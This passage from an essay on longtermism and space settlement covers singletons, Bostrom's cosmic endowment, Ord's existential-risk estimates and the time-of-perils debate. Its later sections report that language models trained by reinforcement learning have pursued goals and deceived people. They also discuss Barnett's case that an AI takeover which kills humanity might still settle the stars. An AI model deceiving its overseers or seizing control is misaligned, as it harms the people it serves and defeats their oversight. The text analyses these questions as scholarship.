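Suppose a hundred independent groups each had a 5 percent chance of sending out settlers. At least one would almost certainly go, since 1 − 0.95^100 is over 99 percent. If a single authority decided for everyone, with the same 5 percent chance of approval, humanity would probably stay at home. A singleton may therefore make settlement less likely, even though it makes settlement easier to manage. If the refusal were permanent, it would count as an existential catastrophe in Bostrom's sense.

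### Governing across light years

If a singleton did allow settlement, it would have to keep control over enormous distances. Andromeda, the nearest large galaxy, is about 2.5 million light years away. News of a revolt there would take about 2.5 million years to reach the Milky Way, and a response would take at least as long to arrive. An essay in Nautilus makes the same point using the example of police who arrive three weeks after a robbery.

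Forethought proposes that every probe carry a superintelligent "nightwatchman", which would stay more powerful than anyone in the colony it helped to found. It would stop the colony from seizing other people's stars, creating astronomical suffering or triggering a disaster that could destroy the universe. It would also stop any probe from leaving without a copy of the nightwatchman. The inhabitants could otherwise govern themselves, and legitimate authorities elsewhere could send updates to the rules.

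These machines could form one singleton under Bostrom's definition even though they could hardly talk to one another, because shared values can count as an agency. *What is a Singleton?* had already described a superintelligence that enforced a few background conditions and was otherwise almost undetectable. But the real decisions would have to come before departure. Forethought acknowledges that a bad code could be locked in and that a bug shared by every copy would endanger every colony. Varying the designs would reduce the second danger, but each new design might have a flaw of its own. The essay's support for the plan depends on strong guarantees that the machines would enforce only the narrow code.

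Even this arrangement could not remain one singleton forever, because in about 150 billion years the expansion of space will have cut the galaxy groups off from one another, and no authority could control more than one of them. Bostrom allowed for many singletons out of causal contact, so each group might have its own. Forethought suggests that the nightwatchmen could then switch themselves off, since a disaster in one group could no longer spread to others, but that would leave nobody to prevent extreme suffering within a group.

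### The endowment in "Superintelligence" (2014)

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom asks how capable a singleton would have to be to settle the universe, and calls the answer the "wise-singleton sustainability threshold". According to *Superintelligence 8*, an online reading group's guide to the chapter, a set of capabilities passes the threshold if a wise singleton that had them could take over much of the accessible universe. "Wise" here means patient and alert to existential risks, and a singleton has no opponents or internal conflicts.

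Bostrom thought the threshold was low enough for humanity's present intelligence to pass it, but that humanity lacked the patience and unity to use that intelligence safely over a very long time. His claim is plausible for reaching nearby stars but less certain for other galaxies, because no one has solved the problem of surviving the crossing. The computer scientist Ernest Davis objected to the chapter's separate assumption that a large gain in intelligence brings a correspondingly large gain in power. He noted that most of the growth in brain size before humans appeared had no such effect. His objection bears on whether an AI could seize control, but not on the threshold claim, which concerns ordinary human intelligence.

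The book also gives a new estimate of the cosmic endowment, the matter and energy that humanity's descendants could reach and use. Probes travelling at 99 percent of the speed of light could reach about 2 × 10^20 stars. If a tenth of those stars had a planet that could support a billion people for a billion years, there could be about 10^35 lives of a century each. Far more lives could be simulated on computers. Bostrom assumed that each star's energy could power 10^47 operations per second, or about 10^67 for all the stars together. Over the roughly 10^18 seconds for which a typical star shines, that makes 10^85 operations. Simulating a human brain for a century would take about 10^27 operations, so the endowment could support at least 10^58 simulated lives.

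At any one time there would be about 10^49 simulated people, compared with 10^38 in "Astronomical Waste". The new estimate assumes about ten million times as many stars and 100,000 times as much computation from each, but also ten times as many operations to simulate a brain. These figures count lives that could exist under the assumptions. Estimating how many lives to expect would also require the probability that anyone creates them. Newberry, in *How many lives does the future hold*, calls Bostrom's figures perhaps the closest thing to a precedent for such an estimate.

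Bostrom argued that a superintelligence with almost any goal would have reason to expand, because matter and energy are useful for nearly everything. But he also argued, in his "orthogonality thesis", that a highly intelligent agent could have almost any goal. As one critic has pointed out, that includes preserving untouched nature, using as few resources as possible, or staying within the solar system, and developers might choose such a goal deliberately. A defender could reply that even an AI with modest aims might expand to protect itself from rivals, but that reply doesn't work if the goal itself forbids expansion.

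### Deferring to a "cosmic host"

All these estimates treat the reachable stars as humanity's to use. Bostrom questioned this in the 2024 manuscript, arguing that there is probably a "cosmic host", one or more beings whose preferences and agreements dominate at the largest scale. This might be advanced alien civilisations, superintelligences, a god, or whoever runs our world if it is a simulation. He thought an infinite universe or a multiverse would make a host likely, but he also thought the observable universe may well contain no other civilisation.

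The host might have norms, and humanity might have practical and moral reasons to respect them. If everyone else in a train's sleeping compartment wants the window open, a passenger strong enough to close it may still have reason not to. Bostrom concluded that any superintelligence humanity builds should be a good "cosmic citizen". It might be allowed to use only "a certain portion" of the resources it controls for its own purposes. The cosmic order would also determine how much influence each civilisation had. Votes might be allocated per person, per civilisation, or even per joule of free energy, and humanity should not insist on the scheme it finds fairest.

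This qualifies humanity's claim to the endowment without making the endowment smaller. Much of the host may be too far away to stop humanity from using every star within reach, but it might still influence humanity indirectly if civilisations that cannot meet consider how they expect one another to behave. Nobody knows what the norms are, or whether there are any, so the argument does not determine how large humanity's portion should be. Bostrom suggested that people could keep their options open until they know more, and said the paper did not try to cover every relevant consideration.

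The manuscript is also in tension with the reasoning of "Astronomical Waste". In 2003 Bostrom had worked out what utilitarians should maximise, but he now warned that a "hard maximizing mindset" might be wrong. He also observed that people would much rather have one galaxy for certain than a 1 percent chance of a hundred. If value added up across galaxies, the two would be equally good. The preference suggests that people could give up most of the endowment and lose little of what they want, although a total utilitarian would still count every life that the other galaxies could have held.

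## How humanity's potential could be lost: Ord's The Precipice (2020)

People might give up most of the reachable galaxies for good reasons, but they could also lose them through an irreversible mistake. In *The Precipice*, Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which consists of all the futures still open to humanity, whether or not anyone expects them to happen. In a Future of Life Institute podcast interview, also titled *The Precipice* (2020), he equated the value of that potential with the value of the best futures humanity could realistically reach.

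The book's last chapter describes humanity's potential by its duration, scale and quality. A typical mammal species lasts about a million years, and humanity has existed for 200,000. Earth should stay habitable for roughly a billion years, and Ord thinks people could extend that to several billion by gradually shading the planet as the Sun brightens. To last longer, they would have to reach other stars, some of which will burn for trillions of years. Scale depends even more directly on settling space, since almost all planets and energy are outside the solar system. Quality depends on it least, because people could pursue better lives on Earth. Ord argues that life's best moments hint at how good ordinary days could become.

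Ord writes that we know of no fundamental obstacle to settling other stars and will probably need far less than a billion years to learn how, but he doesn't predict that humanity will do it. Only 68 years separated the first powered flight from the launch of a spacecraft that has since left the Solar System. Ord said less about whether people should settle other stars, telling Andy Fitch in an interview for the Los Angeles Review of Books only that it "might be best to settle millions of worlds" and let each choose its own course. He also writes in the book that a settlement around another star would "truly expand our potential". By his own definition, though, humanity's potential already includes such futures, and a successful voyage would fulfil some of it.

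### What "potential" means

In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023) examines several precise definitions of potential. If potential is the value of the best future still possible, hardly anything can destroy it. She imagines a global dictatorship that will almost certainly last until humanity dies out, although rebels have about a 1 percent chance of overthrowing it. Under this definition, humanity's potential is intact because the best future is still possible, yet the takeover looks like a catastrophe. Ord's word "realistically" might exclude such slim chances, but Greaves argues that deciding which futures are realistic requires probabilities.

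In a note, Ord also considered defining potential as the value humanity could expect if it followed the best possible course. But the best course for a dictatorship would presumably include the dictator stepping down, so this definition ignores the behaviour that makes the takeover so bad.

Greaves prefers to use expected value, the average value of possible futures weighted by their probabilities. An existential catastrophe is then an event that permanently destroys a large fraction of the expected value of humanity's future, where "large" might mean 50 or 90 percent.

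The choice of definition affects how much space settlement matters. Suppose a future in which humanity settles space is worth 1,000 times as much as one spent on Earth, but humanity has only a one-in-10,000 chance of leaving. An event that made leaving impossible would destroy 99.9 percent of the value of the best future, but only about 9 percent of the expected value. Greaves's definition is clearer, but it makes the size of the loss depend on a forecast of whether people would otherwise have left.

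### Ways to lose it

Ord writes, "Losing our potential means getting locked into a bad set of futures." An engineered pandemic that killed everyone would do this through extinction. An unrecoverable collapse would leave survivors but no civilisation. Ord's example is a disaster that ruins the environment so badly that the survivors remain foragers forever. They could never build a spacecraft, so they would die out when Earth became uninhabitable, if not before.

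In an unrecoverable dystopia, civilisation survives in a terrible form. A totalitarian regime could enforce one against almost everyone's wishes, perhaps using AI to indoctrinate people and suppress dissent. It might ban space travel to stop people escaping, or spread its rule to every world it reached. A dystopia could also arise without anyone wanting it. Shortform, a publisher of book guides, gives the example of economic competition that forces most people into bleak lives on tiny wages. Such competition could also drive space settlement, as in Hanson's race. People might even want a dystopia, for instance if they chose to replace themselves with machines without realising that the machines feel nothing. Those machines could fill the galaxy, so settlement alone doesn't show that humanity's potential has survived.

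A permanent, freely chosen refusal to settle space doesn't fit neatly into any of these categories. Ord's closest example is a world that renounces further technological progress, which he counts as a desired dystopia because natural risks would eventually destroy that world. But a society could keep its technology and deflect asteroids without settling space. If it could change its mind later, it would lose only the galaxies that had moved out of reach in the meantime.

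If it could not, the verdict would depend on how much of what matters lies beyond Earth. A population of ten billion lasting a billion years on Earth would amount to 10^17 century-long lives, a billion-billionth of the 10^35 lives that Bostrom thought planets around other stars could support. A total utilitarian would call staying on Earth an almost total loss, but someone who thinks a happy and lasting civilisation here already has most of what matters would not. Greaves adds that never settling space may not count as a catastrophe, because it is not naturally an event, although an event that made settlement much less likely could count as one.

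### The long reflection

Ord would leave that judgement to later generations. He proposes that humanity first reach "existential security", where existential risk is low and stays low. It should then spend as long as it needs working out what to aim for before setting out to achieve its potential. He calls this period the long reflection, and told Fitch that it could take centuries. Anyone could join the discussion, which would cover how to govern many planets, whether humanity should have one future or a variety, and whether settlements need a constitution to keep them from war.

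The philosopher William MacAskill has suggested waiting much longer, for 10,000 years or perhaps a million, before moving to the stars. MichaelA (2020) collects the interviews in which he proposes this in *Quotes about the long reflection*. On Ord's figures, waiting 10,000 years would put only about two millionths of the reachable galaxies out of range.

Keeping everyone at home that long would be harder and might take a singleton, since one group leaving early would end the wait. Lukas Gloor, whom MichaelA also quotes, has a different doubt. He focuses on preventing suffering and argues that a world run by careful, open-minded altruists needs help least. He expects most future suffering to come from worlds that pass a point of no return before such people gain control.

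### One in six

In 2020 Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe within the next hundred years at about one in six. He put the chance of one caused by unaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals conflict with humanity's, at about one in ten. His estimates were about one in 30 for engineered pandemics and about one in 1,000 each for nuclear war and climate change. He offered these figures as rough orders of magnitude, and they assume that humanity responds to the dangers. If it does nothing, the odds of a catastrophe are closer to two in six, according to the Los Angeles Review of Books' *In Optimism Lies Urgency*.

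The evidence is much better for natural risks than for human-made ones. Humanity has survived about 2,000 centuries, so Ord reasons that the natural risk must be below about one in 1,000 per century. No comparable record exists for engineered pandemics or advanced AI, and his figures for them are personal judgements.

In *The Precipice Revisited* (2024), Ord updated his assessment risk by risk. He became less concerned about climate change because emissions were no longer on the worst path and scientists had narrowed the range of likely warming. Nuclear risk had risen after Russia invaded Ukraine, with a new arms race likely and funding for arms-control work collapsing. He was encouraged by the record speed of the Covid vaccines but disappointed by how little governments spent on preparing for the next pandemic.

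The changes in AI were also mixed. The world's largest companies had begun racing to develop language models. But these models had learned a great deal about human values from human writing, and Ord noted that they were not inherently agents, so the takeover scenario in his book did not directly apply to them. This last reassurance did not hold, because reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding success, led language models to pursue goals and even to deceive, as Ord described in the podcast interview *Will AI Destroy Humanity?* (2025).

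### If machines settle the universe instead

An AI takeover differs from other catastrophes because the machines could then settle the universe themselves. Ord would count digital successors as humanity's "rightful heirs" if they could bring about one of the best futures open to us, but not if what they created had very little value. Greaves points out that even a takeover by machines without feelings need not be a catastrophe if they created large numbers of other beings with good lives.

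Barnett (2026), in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, argues that this possibility undermines the usual case for caution. An asteroid could end all hope of settling space from Earth, but AI systems that killed everyone would probably build a civilisation of their own. This "catastrophe of replacement", as he calls it, would be a disaster for the eight billion people alive, but it would not prevent the 10^23 or more later lives in Bostrom's argument. He concludes that people should weigh it against the lives that faster medical progress could save.

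Barnett would accept a year's delay to cut the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but not a decade's delay to cut it by one. The arithmetic supports both judgements if only people now alive count. Cutting the risk by one percentage point would save 80 million lives in expectation, while about 60 million people die every year.

Barnett reads Bostrom too narrowly, since Bostrom's definition of existential risk already included a drastic loss of potential. The best reply, though, is that a machine civilisation might use the stars for something of little value. Barnett answers one version of this reply by denying that consciousness requires a biological brain. But conscious machines could also use the stars badly, and even a small shortfall would matter. If they achieved 99 percent of the value humanity would have, reducing the risk of takeover by one percentage point would save a ten-thousandth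 of the total. On Bostrom's assumption of a billion years of steady value, a decade's delay would lose only a hundred-millionth.

This reply requires some reason to expect humans to do better than the machines, and Barnett doubts that anyone can predict effects over billions of years. If people have no idea which civilisation would be better, the expected difference is zero, however many stars are at stake. But a system willing to kill eight billion people would show that it lacks values most humans share, which is at least some evidence about how it would use a galaxy.

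Barnett's argument is stronger when he questions whether delay would make a takeover less likely. He argues that aircraft, cars and anaesthesia became safer mainly because people used them widely and fixed what went wrong. That method works only if someone survives the failures to learn from them, but multiplying by an astronomical number can't show that a pause would work any better.

### The time of perils

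If a one-in-six risk recurred every century, humanity could expect only about five more centuries. The philosopher David Thorstad developed this into an objection in "Existential Risk Pessimism and the Time of Perils" (2022). Suppose every century has value v and carries the same risk r of catastrophe, and that a century counts only if humanity survives it. The expected value of the future is

V = v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r,

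or 5v when r is one-sixth. Now suppose that people eliminate the risk for this century only. They are certain of this century's value and then face the same prospects as before, so the future is worth v + 5v = 6v. All that effort has gained a single century's worth of value. The answer is v for any level of risk, because a higher r makes this century more dangerous but also makes the future beyond it shorter.

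Space settlement could make later centuries more valuable, but not by enough for the argument to hold. If value grew with the cube of time, as it might if settlers spread in every direction, eliminating this century's one-in-six risk would be worth about 1,100v. That is a tiny fraction of the value of a future lasting billions of years.

The astronomical figures therefore require that risk, though high now, soon falls to a very low level and stays there. Thorstad calls this the time of perils hypothesis, after a phrase of Carl Sagan's. Risk has to fall quickly because, at one in six per century, humanity would have only a 16 percent chance of surviving ten centuries.

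Ord accepts that risk has to keep falling. *What is existential security* quotes passages from the book in which he calculates that a steady risk of 1 percent per century would give humanity only another 100 centuries on average. If the risk started at 1 percent and fell by a tenth each century, humanity would have a better than 90 percent chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe. He thinks such a decline may be easier than it sounds, because good institutions and a better understanding of risk protect later centuries as well as the present one, and because humanity may eventually run out of dangerous new technologies to invent.

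Independent settlements would also help. If ten worlds each had an independent one-in-six chance of destruction in a given century, the chance of losing all ten would be about one in 60 million. But Ord warns that many risks are not independent. War, disease and tyranny can spread from world to world, and a hostile AI could pursue people wherever they went. If all ten worlds also shared a one-in-1,000 risk of destruction, that shared risk would account for almost all the remaining chance of losing them all. Ord concludes that settlement would make humanity safer but would not be enough by itself.

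These reasons show only how risk could fall, and by Ord's own account human-made risk has been rising since 1945. But the case for reducing risk doesn't need the hypothesis to be probable. Even if survivors of this century had only a 1 percent chance of enjoying a billion safe years (ten million centuries), eliminating a one-in-six risk now would be worth about 17,000 centuries in expectation. Thorstad's objection defeats the astronomical argument only for people who think lasting safety is extremely unlikely.

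### Surviving without flourishing

Bostrom later turned "Minimize existential risk!" into a rule of thumb called Maxipok, which tells people to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a paper from Forethought, objects that some of these outcomes could be far better than others. Let P be the probability of avoiding catastrophe and K the expected value of the future if humanity does avoid it. If an action changes them from P₀ and K₀ to P₁ and K₁, the expected value of the future changes by

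(P₁ − P₀)K₀ + P₁(K₁ − K₀).

Maxipok counts only the gain in safety, P₁ − P₀. The paper's example is a world government that would eliminate a 1 percent risk of extinction from bioterrorism but permanently make the future 5 percent worse, through authoritarian control and a loss of diversity. Safety adds 1 percent of K₀ and the worse future subtracts 5 percent, for a net loss of 4 percent, but the government would still be the right choice under Maxipok.

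The rule would be safe if almost every future were either close to the best possible or nearly worthless. Bostrom suggested that sufficiently good civilisations might all converge on the best path. *Beyond Existential Risk* replies that an immortal dictator could learn what is good and not care. Very rich people might run out of selfish uses for their wealth and spend the rest on their ideals, but those ideals could be mistaken. They might, for example, fill the galaxies with temples to a favoured god. Different groups could also divide the stars between them and use some shares well and others badly, so the total value would fall somewhere in the middle.

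Ord could reply that a civilisation stuck with a tiny fraction of the possible value has already suffered an existential catastrophe. That covers drastic losses, but not the 5 percent in the example. His definition also requires that good futures be lost, so it excludes a civilisation that settles every galaxy within reach and keeps the best futures open throughout, but never pursues them.

MacAskill makes a similar case in *Better Futures* (2025), a series of essays for Forethought. Suppose humanity has an 80 percent chance of surviving, but the futures in which it survives achieve, on average, only a tenth of the best possible value. Making survival certain would add 2 percent of the best possible value (0.2 × 0.1). Making the surviving futures as good as possible would add 72 percent (0.8 × 0.9), or 36 times as much. This compares the size of the two problems, not how much anyone can do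 about them. Preventing a pandemic may be easier than improving the values of a civilisation that doesn't exist yet.

*Beyond Existential Risk* answers that some of those values could become permanent within our lifetimes, through decisions about who controls advanced AI, what rights digital beings have and who owns resources in space. One of its proposals is a temporary ban on claiming or settling those resources, to give people time to choose well.
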